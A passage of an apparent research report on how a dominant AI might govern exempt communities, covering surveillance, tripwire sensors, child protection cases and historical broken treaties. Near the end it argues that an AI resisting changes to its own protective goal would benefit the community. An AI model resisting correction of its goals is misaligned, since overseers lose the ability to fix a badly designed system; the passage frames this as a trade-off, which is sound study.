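Other researchers start with the boundary between a person and the world. Lakin, in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who defines a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions in a physical or abstract space. Critch's examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard and a firewall around a computer network. Roughly, if the ridge around Ruth's valley were a perfect boundary and you knew everything that had crossed it, learning more about the outside wouldn't help you predict what happened inside.

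Relying on boundaries has an advantage over relying on wishes, because an observer can often see where a boundary is and measure what passes through it, but has to guess what the person behind it wants. It might also let an AI respect Ruth without first extrapolating what she would want.

Cederborg argues that even a perfect membrane wouldn't keep Steve safe. An AI that has no effect on anything Steve does or experiences, and can't learn anything from inside his membrane, could still create minds he would care about and hurt them elsewhere without telling him. It could learn which minds to create from someone who knew Steve before the AI existed. In Ruth's case, the AI might torment a copy of her dead husband while her valley stayed peaceful.

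The membrane's designers could forbid this trick, but an AI that wanted to hurt Ruth would look for others, including some that no human could think of. Cederborg concludes that the membrane must also cover the AI's choice of preferences about the person inside. He also doubts Critch's suggestion that boundaries might provide a fallback that everyone could be treated as having agreed to in advance. Two people who each want the AI to punish the other as a heretic would never agree to such a fallback, for the same reason that Cederborg thinks no action by a powerful AI is a Pareto improvement.

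### Necessary but not sufficient

Cederborg calls individual influence necessary for a safe AI but far from sufficient. He illustrates this with another Gregg, who demands that any AI torture all heretics and regards most people as heretics. This Gregg will reject every AI that most of us would consider good, so if he approves of a design, we should throw it out. But he would also reject an AI that tortured everyone, himself included, so his disapproval is no evidence that a design is good.

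Similarly, designers can reject an AI that clearly gives people no say over its preferences about them, but giving people that say isn't enough reason to trust an AI. Cederborg compares this work to making a bulletproof vest for someone who may insist on going into a gunfight. The vest won't stop a bullet to the head or ensure that the wearer wins, but it is still worth wearing.

Few people have tested these arguments. Cederborg and Chi write in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that no research project is dedicated to examining such goals before someone builds an AI to pursue them. Chi adds that she hasn't thought deeply about many of the post's points and disagrees with some of its details.

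Some of Cederborg's readers question whether anyone would build the AI he worries about. One argues that developers will make AIs that follow instructions, partly because they would rather have an AI serve their own goals than everyone's. This reader thinks researchers should study those AIs first. Cederborg replies that an obedient AI could come first and a supreme one later. Arbital's plan for CEV also begins with a more limited AI. The reader largely agrees, but still thinks flaws in obedient AIs are more urgent.

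Another reader pointed out that a strong party accepts a deal only if it expects to do better than it would by force. Governments with large armies would need a reason to accept an AI that let every individual overrule them on some questions. The only reason Ruth can offer, which might persuade them, is that each official is also an individual and could end up in Dave's position.

If she got a say, she would have to decide what to ask the AI to want. If she asked it to have no preferences about her, it would never set out to harm her, but it would also have no reason of its own to move the dam. To save her pasture, she would have to ask the AI to want her to keep it, and let it learn enough about grass, sheep and Ruth to know what that required. Fred could ask it to want him to have the same pasture, and she would have no say over that, because his wish is about himself.

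## When the AI would have to intervene inside an exempt community

Suppose the AI wants Ruth and her 499 neighbours to keep their valley and has promised to stay out of it. Then a man there starts growing a deadly virus in his barn, and a couple lock up their fifteen-year-old daughter because she wants to leave for the city. Most people would want the AI to intervene in at least one of these cases, but they disagree about which. The virus endangers outsiders who never accepted the risk, while the girl's captivity endangers nobody outside the valley, and her parents would say it is the sort of family matter that the promise covers.

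### How a small community could endanger everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks this has been luck. A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium. He asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. No government could have removed all the glass and metal, and sooner or later people would have started destroying cities.

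Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve its worst coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

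Small groups matter because even a small residual could do great harm. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and that no punishment would deter them. At exactly one in a million, the chance that Ruth's valley contains such a person is 1 in 2,000. But if 1 percent of humanity lived in valleys like hers, there would be 160,000 valleys, containing about 80 such people in total. If each could destroy a city, together they could destroy 80 cities. If one release of a virus could kill billions, a single person would be enough. Bostrom thinks that even if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make the virus, someone would probably destroy civilization with it within a few years.

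The valleys could turn away anyone who seemed dangerous, but this would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a future weapon would need before it devastated civilization. If the number could equally well fall anywhere in a range of four powers of ten, halving the residual would remove only

log₁₀ 2 / 4 ≈ 7.5 percent

of the risk. Bostrom's own rough figure is 5 or 10 percent. The founders also can't screen their descendants. Over a thousand years, about 16,500 people would live in Ruth's valley, and the chance that at least one of them belonged to the residual would rise to about 1 in 60.

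A singleton would have ended the semi-anarchic condition everywhere else, and an unwatched valley would restore a little of it. Bostrom considers a similar case, a country that refuses to monitor its citizens because it values their privacy or freedom. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom would call that country a delinquent member of the international community, however well it governed itself otherwise. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. By this standard, the valley would be delinquent even if all of Ruth's neighbours were peaceful.

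All this depends on whether the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom leaves that question open, but thinks nobody should be confident that there isn't one. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and points to the dangers of relying too heavily on governance.

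Ruth also makes her own argument that a community's danger depends on its tools. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. If the AI controlled those machines, it could check what entered the valley and ignore most of what people did there. A community of ambitious biologists would need far more watching than one of shepherds. The exception is a weapon like the glass-and-battery bomb, which anyone could make from household objects. A superintelligence might be able to work out whether such weapons exist, but it could hardly publish a list of them, because that would help people build them.

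### How much the AI would have to see

When anyone can make a weapon, Bostrom thinks prevention would require near-constant surveillance. In his illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyzes the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. If the system cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global output, and covering Ruth's valley would cost $70,000 a year.

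The name "freedom tag" is deliberately Orwellian, and Bostrom doesn't say that the benefits outweigh the dangers. One danger he lists is that people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives could no longer take refuge in anonymity. An enclave exists to provide that kind of refuge, but a resident with a freedom tag would be watched more closely than most people are today.

Bostrom mentions milder versions, such as requiring only people on a list of special concern to wear tags, or having a government build the system but leave most of it switched off. But he warns that an easily made weapon could be used within hours or days of its discovery. If so, the AI would have to install its cameras in the valley long before it had any reason to turn them on.

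Peterson and colleagues offer a less intrusive option. They distinguish three styles of monitoring. In the first, ordinary surveillance, the authorities watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. In the second, citizens can also watch the authorities, which can limit the abuse but leaves nobody with any privacy. In the third, which they prefer, a decentralized network of automatic agents collects information and reveals it to humans only if it meets a *tripwire*, a criterion that everyone has agreed on in advance.

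They describe an early experiment by William Binney, then a senior official at the United States National Security Agency. His system, ThinThread, filtered and encrypted the data it collected, and analysts could read a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the September 11 attacks in 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

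In the valley, a tripwire might be a sealed sensor that tests the streams for the genetic material of dangerous viruses and can send only one message, "found". Peterson and colleagues want to keep information from human officials, but Ruth mainly wants to keep it from the AI. The sensor would therefore have to be too simple to record a conversation, and someone the valley trusted would have to build it or take it apart to check it. These requirements are easier to meet with a virus detector than with a device that must judge whether people are behaving suspiciously.

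A tripwire that goes off by mistake would also bring the AI into the valley for nothing. Suppose 80 million people live in exempt communities, 80 of them begin preparing attacks in the same year, and the sensors catch 99 percent of those attackers. The results depend heavily on how often the sensors flag an innocent person:

| Innocent people flagged each year | False alarms per attacker caught | Needless visits to Ruth's valley |
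|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | one every 2 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | one every 20 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | one every 200 years |

Ruth might put up with a visit every twenty years, but dangerous biology is hard to detect with such limited checks. Peterson and colleagues note that satellites can see much of what a nuclear weapons programme requires, whereas a biological weapon might need only a small laboratory and general-purpose equipment, so inspectors would have to check at the molecular level. They add that the illegal drug trade has continued on a huge scale despite decades of effort to stop it.

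### Waiting for the attack

The AI could watch the valley much less if it could defeat attacks after they began. Peterson and colleagues describe such a defence, a network of machines spread through the environment that detect an attack and respond to it. They call it an *active shield*, Eric Drexler's term, and think it is much more achievable than preventing every attack.

Suppose a virus escapes from the valley and the number of infected people doubles every three days. One case would become about 1,000 in 30 days, and the virus would reach all 8 billion people in about 100 days. If the AI notices it at 1,000 cases and can cure everyone within six days, about 4,000 people would be infected. The AI could then test the air in cities and leave barns alone. But a virus that spread for three months without symptoms might get past the shield, and people outside might not accept even 4,000 infections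 for the sake of someone else's privacy.

The shield was meant for a world with many powers. Its machines would watch one another and act against any that malfunctioned, and everyone would switch it on at the same time so that nobody had to trust a single institution. Peterson and colleagues worry that whoever was ready first might attack before the others could deploy it, and they see no simple answer. Under a singleton, no rival could strike first. But if one AI ran every machine, the shield would lose the independent checks that were the main reason to trust it.

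### Why an AI ban needs a stronger AI

Ruth's neighbours have banned AI, but their grandchildren might build one that could threaten the AI outside. A slow response might work against a virus, but it could come too late to control a rival AI that improved itself quickly.

In a footnote to *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, kh says that the AI enforcing a ban will plausibly have to stay more capable than the settlers forever. Since kh would also like humans to become far more intelligent over time, the AI would have to keep improving as they did, or else hold them back.

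The AI might be able to monitor an exempt community from far away. Large computers use a lot of electricity and give off heat, which a satellite could measure without listening to anyone. This would work well as long as running an advanced AI took a building full of machines. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If artificial minds became equally efficient, 500 of them would use 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles, and a satellite couldn't distinguish their heat from that of a farmhouse kitchen.

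### Whether distance removes the danger

On Earth, a quarantine could partly replace monitoring. If Owen, the vet who wants to leave, spent a month in isolation before moving to the coast, he would be much less likely to carry a virus there. But birds could still carry one out of the valley, and within seconds someone could radio out instructions for building an AI.

The danger from settlers in another galaxy would depend on how long they had slept. If they woke early, a rival AI built there could still spread to many other galaxies. If they woke after cosmic expansion had isolated their group of galaxies, and no one else lived in that group, their viruses and AIs couldn't hurt anyone else.

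At that point, protecting outsiders is no longer a reason for the ban. kh would let the settlers kill themselves with engineered viruses but not with AI, although neither would harm anyone else. The best defence is that the settlers asked for a world without AI, and somebody has to keep it that way. But their great-grandchildren didn't ask for it, and if they all wanted to build an AI, the enforcer could stop them only by overruling everyone affected.

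### Leaving cruelty alone

kh would also leave the galaxy alone if its people became fascist or ran a vast torture operation, and notes that some people consider factory farming to be one. That example makes it harder to insist that a decent AI would simply stop all torture. Ines, who wants no animal to live on a farm anywhere, would be glad of such a rule and might try to extend it to Ruth's flock. Before it could protect victims, the AI would have to decide who counted as one.

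Kukathas reached a similar conclusion about communities on Earth, mainly because an authority that can rescue people from any community can also oppress any community, and it may be wrong about what cruelty is. If many separate authorities govern, each one's mistakes affect fewer people. In *Cultural Toleration* (1997), he accepted that, on his view, communities might leave children illiterate, arrange marriages for the young, and deny ordinary medical care even to children.

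Critics call the people at risk *minorities within minorities*. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that defenders of group rights pay too little attention to the home, where families often enforce a culture's rules about women. A group's spokesmen are usually older men, so she wanted younger women to take part whenever a group negotiated its rights. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she added that girls are often less able than boys to use a right to leave the group. They may have less schooling and marry earlier, and their upbringing may make leaving unthinkable.

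In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry was willing to let adults belong to very illiberal groups if they could leave without losing too much. He separated the losses that a state should prevent from those it shouldn't. If Owen leaves, he can no longer take part in the valley's festivals, and no government could change that. His old friends may refuse to speak to him, which is their right. But if the valley also keeps everything he has worked for, Barry would allow the state to intervene. On this view, the valley might owe Owen some payment for his share of the flock, regardless of its charter's rules on common ownership.

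A governing AI might be kinder and better informed than any official, which weakens Kukathas's argument because there is less reason to fear that it would break up families out of prejudice or laziness. But a singleton's mistakes apply everywhere, and no other authority could show that it was wrong, which strengthens his argument. Okin's proposal would become easier to carry out, since an AI could speak to every girl privately in her own language, though it would need to reach her without her father's permission.

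### The Amish children

The United States Supreme Court faced a version of this dispute in 1972 in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, much of which is reprinted by Teaching American History. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller, who were Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy, a Conservative Amish Mennonite, took their children out after the eighth grade, at 14 and 15. They believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's, and would take the children away from the community at the age when they should be learning farm work and preparing for adult baptism. A county court fined each man $5.

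The Supreme Court decided for the parents, six to one. Chief Justice Burger wrote that only an interest of the highest order could override a legitimate claim to religious freedom, and that one or two more years of school would do little to serve such an interest. Wisconsin had argued that some children would leave the community and be badly prepared for life outside. Burger called this highly speculative. He saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, and thought hard-working people with practical training would find jobs.

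Justice White, who sided with the parents, was less sure about this. According to Morgan (1986), he pointed out in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)* that many Amish children did leave as adults and had to make their way in the larger world. Members of the majority therefore disagreed about how often children used their right to leave.

Justice Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. He thought that if a child was mature enough to disagree with her parents, the judges should ask for her views before exempting the family. The website Oyez Oyez Oh Yay notes that Douglas accepted the judgment in Frieda Yoder's case because she had testified, but he didn't accept it for the other two families. Justices Stewart and Brennan replied that nothing in the record suggested the children's beliefs differed from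 their parents', though nobody had asked the other children.

Ruth would probably have lost this case. Burger wrote that a way of life based on purely secular considerations had no such protection, such as that of Thoreau, who rejected the values of his time and went to live alone at Walden Pond. Ruth is much more like Thoreau than the Amish. Burger also relied on almost 300 years of consistent Amish practice, while Ruth's neighbours wrote their charter only a few years ago. He stressed that he wasn't protecting a group that had recently discovered some more enlightened way to bring up children.

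The AI needn't follow American law, but its rule would change the dispute about preparation for life outside. A young woman who left the valley at 18 could have a tireless private teacher and might catch up in a few years, so missing high school would matter less than it did in Wisconsin. But a boy who died at nine of an illness the AI could have cured would never get the chance to leave. This suggests the AI has a stronger reason to prevent permanent harm to children than to insist on what they learn, even though medical treatment would intrude on the valley more than a lesson would.

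### Infants and artificial minds

Douglas proposed asking the child, but a baby can't answer. Yudkowsky imagined people so committed to individual rights that they would give infants their own private universes, regardless of what anyone else thought. He feared that such babies might never become recognizably human, and this seemed to him like following a philosophy to a disastrous conclusion. He admitted that later generations might condemn him for having put infants' free will at risk.

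Humanity might instead require every young mind to reach a certain stage before choosing its own path. In Yudkowsky's example, a six-year-old must first grow into an eighteen-year-old. If the AI adopted this rule, nobody could be exempt from birth. A baby born in Ruth's valley would be under outside protection for eighteen years, even though everyone around it had asked to be left alone.

An artificial mind might never reach an age at which anyone asked what it wanted. If a man in a more technical enclave copied a person's mind onto a computer and tormented the copy, it couldn't walk to an embassy or testify in court, and its neighbours wouldn't know that it existed. The copy might need so little space and power that the AI could find it only by inspecting computers or tracking every machine able to run one.

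Even then, it would have to decide whether the copy could feel anything. kh leaves open whether an AI-free galaxy should allow human mind uploads. If uploads were allowed and the enforcer's only duty was to prevent AI, an upload's owner could do whatever he liked with it. This is harder to defend than leaving the settlers unprotected, because the settlers chose the galaxy and even their children could organize and resist, while the upload would depend on its owner for its continued existence.

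### The least power the AI could keep in Ruth's valley

These views leave the AI with very different powers over the valley and lead to different results for the girl in the barn:

| Position | Minimum power the AI keeps | What it does for the girl |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce only a ban on AI | To detect and stop AI projects | Nothing |
| Prevent mass destruction too | To detect and stop preparations for an attack | Nothing |
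| Kukathas's toleration | None over how residents treat each other | Nothing while she is in the valley |
| Barry's conditions on leaving | To check children's education and limit what leaving costs | Frees her and protects her chance to leave as an adult |
| Okin's concern for women and girls | To speak to them alone, at home if necessary | Asks her what she wants, without her parents present |
| The *Yoder* majority | To act if parents endanger a child's health or safety | Frees her, but probably leaves her with her parents |
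| Douglas's dissent | To hear mature children before exempting their parents | Gives weight to her own wishes, at least about school |
| Growing up before choosing | To make sure that every child can reach adulthood | Protects her until 18, when she can decide for herself |

Someone could combine several of these, for example by preventing mass destruction and also hearing the children. But the methods don't overlap much. A sensor that tests streams for viruses won't detect a locked barn, so an AI could guard the outside world very well and have no information about the girl.

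The least intrusive way to find her may be a regular conversation. Every child in the valley could talk with someone from outside for an hour a year, and if a child didn't appear, the AI could look for her. With 100 children, this would take 100 hours a year and require no cameras. The conversations would miss a girl too frightened to speak, and would do nothing for an artificial mind that nobody had declared. Many residents would still hate the arrangement, but it would intrude on them far less than a freedom tag.

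### What evidence should change people's minds

People who want the AI to monitor exempt communities for weapons should support less monitoring if the AI's defences improve faster than methods of attack. The AI could test this by releasing a harmless microbe at a secret time and measuring how long its sensors took to detect it. If they reliably detected it within days, and cures followed as quickly, the case for searching a community's barns would be weak. Opponents of all monitoring should accept some if evidence showed that a few people with ordinary tools could kill millions before any defence could respond.

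Trials could also show how narrow the monitoring can be. Volunteers could live normally beside the sensors for ten years while others tried to smuggle dangerous materials past them. The trial would measure false alarms and missed attacks, and independent engineers could check whether any other information had leaked out. A good result would answer many of Ruth's objections, though ThinThread's replacement is a reason to ask whether a narrow system would stay narrow.

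It would be harder to learn whether the young are free to leave. The number who leave is ambiguous, since people may stay because they are happy or afraid, and many may leave because the valley is cruel or because it is unusually good at letting its children go. It would be more informative to have every sixteen-year-old spend a year outside, with a guaranteed place to stay, and then choose whether to return. If most came back and could explain what they had given up, outsiders would have less reason to interfere with how the valley raises its children. If all the boys went but the girls' parents kept finding reasons to keep them at home, the AI would have good grounds to ask the girls themselves whether they wanted to go.

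## Whether a supreme power's guarantee can be relied on

The AI would have to promise not to use any powers in the valley beyond those it kept there. Even if Ruth and her neighbours negotiated excellent limits on sensors, visits and rescues, they might still wonder whether the AI would respect those limits in fifty years.

### A promise nobody can enforce

If Fred sells Ruth hay and doesn't deliver it, she can sue him, warn the neighbours and buy from someone else next year. She trusts him partly because he knows this. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the right to be sued benefits companies because it lets them make promises that others will trust. A singleton can't offer that reassurance. Nobody can resist it, so its promises hold only as long as it wants to keep them. This is a severe form of what political scientists call the *commitment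 problem*.

Suppose the AI would gain *g* by breaking its promise, other people could then make it lose *L*, and it values keeping the promise at *w*. It keeps the promise as long as

*w* + *L* ≥ *g*.

For Fred, *L* includes the court case and the lost customers. For a singleton, *L* is zero, so Ruth depends entirely on *w* staying above *g*. She has little influence over *w* or *g*, and *g* could rise sharply if someone found a use for the rock under her pasture.

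Rulers have sometimes eased this problem by giving up power. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying more than £1 million he had borrowed, mostly from London bankers, and they couldn't force him to pay. North and Weingast (1989) argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* that lenders became far more willing after the revolution of 1688, because Parliament gained control of royal finances and the Crown could no longer break its promises to them so easily. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. But the Crown accepted the new limits partly because it needed money for a war with France. The AI has no similar reason to accept limits, because it needs nothing from Ruth.

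A guarantee is less likely to hold the longer it has to last. If a guarantor has a 1 percent chance each year of changing its mind, its promise has about a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand.

### The Cherokee treaties

The United States has made many guarantees to peoples who could not defeat it. In the Treaty of Holston (1791), it "solemnly" guaranteed to the Cherokee nation all the land it had not given up. The Cherokees had some leverage then, because they could fight and Spain, which held Florida, was a possible ally. By the 1820s Spain had gone and Britain no longer supported native nations in the region. Georgia wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold there in 1829.

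The Cherokees described what happened next in a complaint reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831). They had taken up farming, opened schools and courts, and adopted a constitution modelled on the American one, as the government had encouraged them to do. Georgia then passed laws that divided their territory among five of its counties, cancelled Cherokee law and barred Cherokees from testifying in most cases involving white people. Presidents Monroe and Adams had refused to let Georgia drive the Cherokees out by force. The treaties had not changed when the Cherokees appealed to the next president, Andrew Jackson, but he replied that he had no power to protect them against Georgia's laws.

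Chief Justice Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, described the treaties as still in force but ruled that the Cherokees couldn't bring the case before the Court because they were not a foreign state. He called native peoples "domestic dependent nations", compared them to a ward with a guardian, and wrote of the American government that they "rely upon its kindness and its power". Ruth would have much the same relationship to the AI.

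A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Jackson's government did nothing to make Georgia comply. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up the whole territory. The nation's elected leaders rejected it, but the Senate approved it with exactly the votes it needed, and in 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 people west. Historians often estimate that around 4,000 of them died.

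That treaty contained a new guarantee that no state or territory would ever include the Cherokees' new land without their consent. In 1907 the land became part of Oklahoma.

### How Congress broke up the reservations

Ohio State University's history site Origins explains that before 1887, families on many reservations could settle, plant crops and own what they built, but the land belonged to the whole nation. Ruth's 500 neighbours hold their flock in a similar way. In this report's terms, Congress replaced enclaves with reserved shares when it passed the Dawes Act of 1887, which let the president divide such land into private plots. The head of a family usually got 160 acres (65 hectares), slightly more than Ruth's farm, and others got less.

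Many of the sponsors thought private farms would help the people who received them. But once everyone had a plot, officials treated the rest of a reservation as surplus and opened it to settlers. The government was also supposed to hold each plot in trust for 25 years so that its owner couldn't lose it. But in 1906, as Project 1492 recounts, Congress let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he judged "competent", and the land then became taxable. Many owners sold their land or lost it over unpaid taxes.

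The Dawes Act exempted the Cherokees and several other nations, whose treaties gave them stronger title to their land. Congress withdrew most of that exemption eleven years later, in the Curtis Act of 1898.

A Kiowa leader named Lone Wolf tested whether a treaty could stop the United States from dividing his people's reservation. In the 1867 treaty, the United States had agreed with the Kiowa and Comanche that no sale of their shared reservation would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 government negotiators brought back an agreement to divide the reservation. The Interior Department later found the agreement 23 signatures short, even counting only men aged 21 or older. Congress approved an amended version anyway in 1900, and the next year the government opened about two million acres to settlers by lottery.

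The Supreme Court held in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could override a treaty with a native nation, and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith. Lone Wolf had a written guarantee with an exact threshold and evidence that the government hadn't met it, but the government could still release itself from the guarantee.

Native nations in the United States lost well over half their land between 1887 and 1934. *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page from the American emergency agency FEMA, reports that their holdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million, a loss of 65 percent. The reference publisher EBSCO puts the 1934 total slightly higher, at 52 million acres, which fits the loss of more than 86 million acres given in the National Library of Medicine's *1887*.

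Congress ended the policy in 1934 with the Indian Reorganization Act, which, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, restored tribal authority over reservations. No outside power forced it to. Some of the old promises also still had some legal force. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma, so the state had no right to prosecute a Native American for a serious crime there. The Creeks benefited from a written treaty and judges independent of Congress. But the majority added that Congress could still abolish the reservation if it said so clearly.

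### Åland

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands between Sweden and Finland. When Finland became independent in 1917, most islanders wanted to join Sweden. In 1921 the Council of the League of Nations gave the islands to Finland on condition that it protect their language and self-government. Schools would teach in Swedish, newcomers would wait five years to vote in local elections, and residents could buy back land sold to outsiders. If the islanders complained that Finland was breaking these terms, Finland had to forward the complaint to the Council. Ten states also signed a treaty that made the islands neutral and banned fortifications there.

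Although others chose the terms of their autonomy, the islanders could complain to somebody besides Finland. They also had a friendly and richer neighbour in Sweden, and Finland was a new country that wanted other governments' approval. The islands' military value probably helped too. Guns on Åland could threaten Stockholm and shipping to northern Sweden. Several powers cared who controlled the islands, and each preferred a neutral Åland to one that a rival had fortified.

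More surprisingly, Åland kept its autonomy after the League dissolved in 1946, and Finland later extended it. Today Finland's parliament can't change the autonomy law for Åland's roughly 30,000 people unless Åland's own parliament agrees. Finns now seem to accept the guarantee, which began under foreign supervision, as part of how their country works. That is encouraging for Ruth, but nobody knows how much of Finland's restraint would survive if Sweden and the rest of the world disappeared.

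### North Sentinel Island

India guarantees that the people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, will be left alone, though they have probably never heard of this guarantee. Indian law has barred outsiders from the island since 1956, and boats may not come within five nautical miles. In the 1990s India stopped sending groups with gifts, partly because the islanders may have no immunity to common diseases. In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. The authorities left his body there and did not prosecute any islanders.

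No foreign power guarantees this arrangement, and the few islanders, armed with bows, couldn't hold off the Indian navy. India seems to leave them alone because officials and much of the public think it should. It also helps that the island covers only about 60 square kilometres and has no natural harbour.

India's treatment of Great Nicobar, farther south, suggests how much that may matter. The same law protects the Shompen, a small group who live mostly in its forests. But the island lies near one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and in 2022 India approved a port, an airport and a new town there, partly on land inside the tribal reserve. The government says the Shompen will be safe, but anthropologists and campaigners have warned that disease and the loss of forest could destroy them. Both islands had the same guarantor and the same law, and the main difference was the land's value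 to other people.

### What a singleton would take away

These few cases can't establish a general rule, but they do show which supports a guarantee can have.

| Guarantee | What restrained the guarantor | What would be left under a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Cherokee land in 1791 | Cherokee fighters and the possibility of foreign allies | Nothing |
| The Creek reservation in 2020 | Judges independent of Congress | Judges, if the AI chose to obey them |
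| Åland in 1921 | Sweden, the League and rival navies | Nothing |
| Åland today | Finnish law and habit, and Finland's reputation abroad | The law and habit, if the AI had anything like them |
| North Sentinel | Indian opinion and the island's low value | Both, while they lasted |

Bostrom thinks outside pressures, such as invasion by other states, limit the damage when a state goes bad. Those pressures would also be missing if a singleton broke a promise. If the AI took Ruth's valley, no foreign court would hear her case and no neighbouring power would protest on her behalf. Titles to distant stars handed out on an Inheritance Day would be just as insecure.

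The low value of the land is the one external protection that an AI might strengthen. Ruth's 50 hectares are about one part in 300 million of the Earth's land, and a far smaller part of what an AI could reach in space. If the AI cared even slightly about keeping its word, the valley would seldom be worth breaking a promise for. An AI that cared only about producing as much of something as possible would still take the valley, because even half a square kilometre would let it produce slightly more. Even an AI that cared about keeping its word could face a case like Great Nicobar, where someone has a good reason to want one particular place.

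The other entries in the table that might survive are all forms of the guarantor's own wish to keep its word. An AI might differ from a government in this respect.

### A guarantor that doesn't change its mind

The Cherokee treaties failed without being repealed, because Jackson replaced a president who had been willing to enforce them. Human governments are made up of people who age, lose elections and die, and their successors want other things. An AI's guarantee might not have this weakness, because an AI needn't have successors.

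Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, might remain stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent internal challenges. That stability could preserve a guarantee as easily as a tyranny. But the same technologies would also stop anyone from correcting the AI if it had made Ruth a bad promise or no promise at all.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, worked out how such stability might be possible. Their subject is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. They argue that it would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

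1. A computer can store a description of a goal exactly, while a human tradition drifts as people retell it.
2. Copies kept in many places can repair one another, so a fire or a failing disk destroys nothing.
3. AI workers needn't grow old or train replacements with different values. If one begins to drift, the others can compare it with a stored original and reset it.
4. When a case arises that nobody foresaw, the institution can consult a stored mind that understands what its founders meant.
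5. If the institution also has overwhelming power, no rival can overthrow it.

A simple calculation shows why the second step is plausible. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of damage between one check and the next, and each check accepts the version that most copies share. With five copies, the chance that most are damaged at the same check is about 1 in 100,000. With fifteen, it is less than one in a trillion. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A mistake in the original would appear in every copy, and the checks would preserve it.

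However, to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, an institution could run no more than about a one in ten trillion risk of failure each year, and nobody has built anything close to that reliable. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky admitted that his discussion of lasting lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked an in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and his co-authors supplied much of the missing detail, but they showed what would be feasible, not that anyone will do it.

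Later writers have mostly worried about permanence. MacAskill (2025) argued in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that AI-run institutions are one of several ways decisions made this century could last indefinitely. The proposed ban on selling galaxies reflects the same worry. Ruth, unusually, wants one small decision to be irreversible, but she might reasonably be uneasy about an AI that could make it so.

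### A guarantee in the AI's goals, or in other people's wishes

The stability that Finnveden and colleagues describe would help Ruth only if leaving the valley alone were part of the AI's own goal. If the AI left her alone only because the included wanted it to, she would still lose her exemption when they changed their minds.

Even then, the safeguards against drift would be working properly, because they would protect the AI's obedience to the included, not its promise to Ruth. She would again be in the position of the Cherokees, who faced an army that reliably served a public they could not rely on.

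The idealized wishes of the people included might at least be steadier than the wishes of an electorate, because an AI that extrapolated people's idealized wishes well would already have accounted for many of their passing moods.

A guarantee in the AI's own goals wouldn't depend on their wishes. It would also be stronger than any treaty, because an AI doesn't decide whether to care about its goals the way Congress decided whether to obey the Kiowa treaty. An AI with the goal of protecting the valley would also have a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since it might no longer protect the valley if they did. AI researchers usually regard this tendency as a danger because it would make a badly designed AI hard to correct, but in this case it would benefit Ruth.

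The guarantee's reliability would depend largely on how the AI's goal was built. If leaving the valley alone were one aim among thousands, the AI could abandon it whenever enough of the others favored doing so. Ruth would need a fixed limit that no benefit elsewhere could outweigh. But someone would have to word that limit, and they might get it wrong. If a landslide buried the valley, an AI bound to leave it exactly as it was might refuse to let her dig it out with borrowed machinery, while one guided by other people's goodwill might find her somewhere similar.

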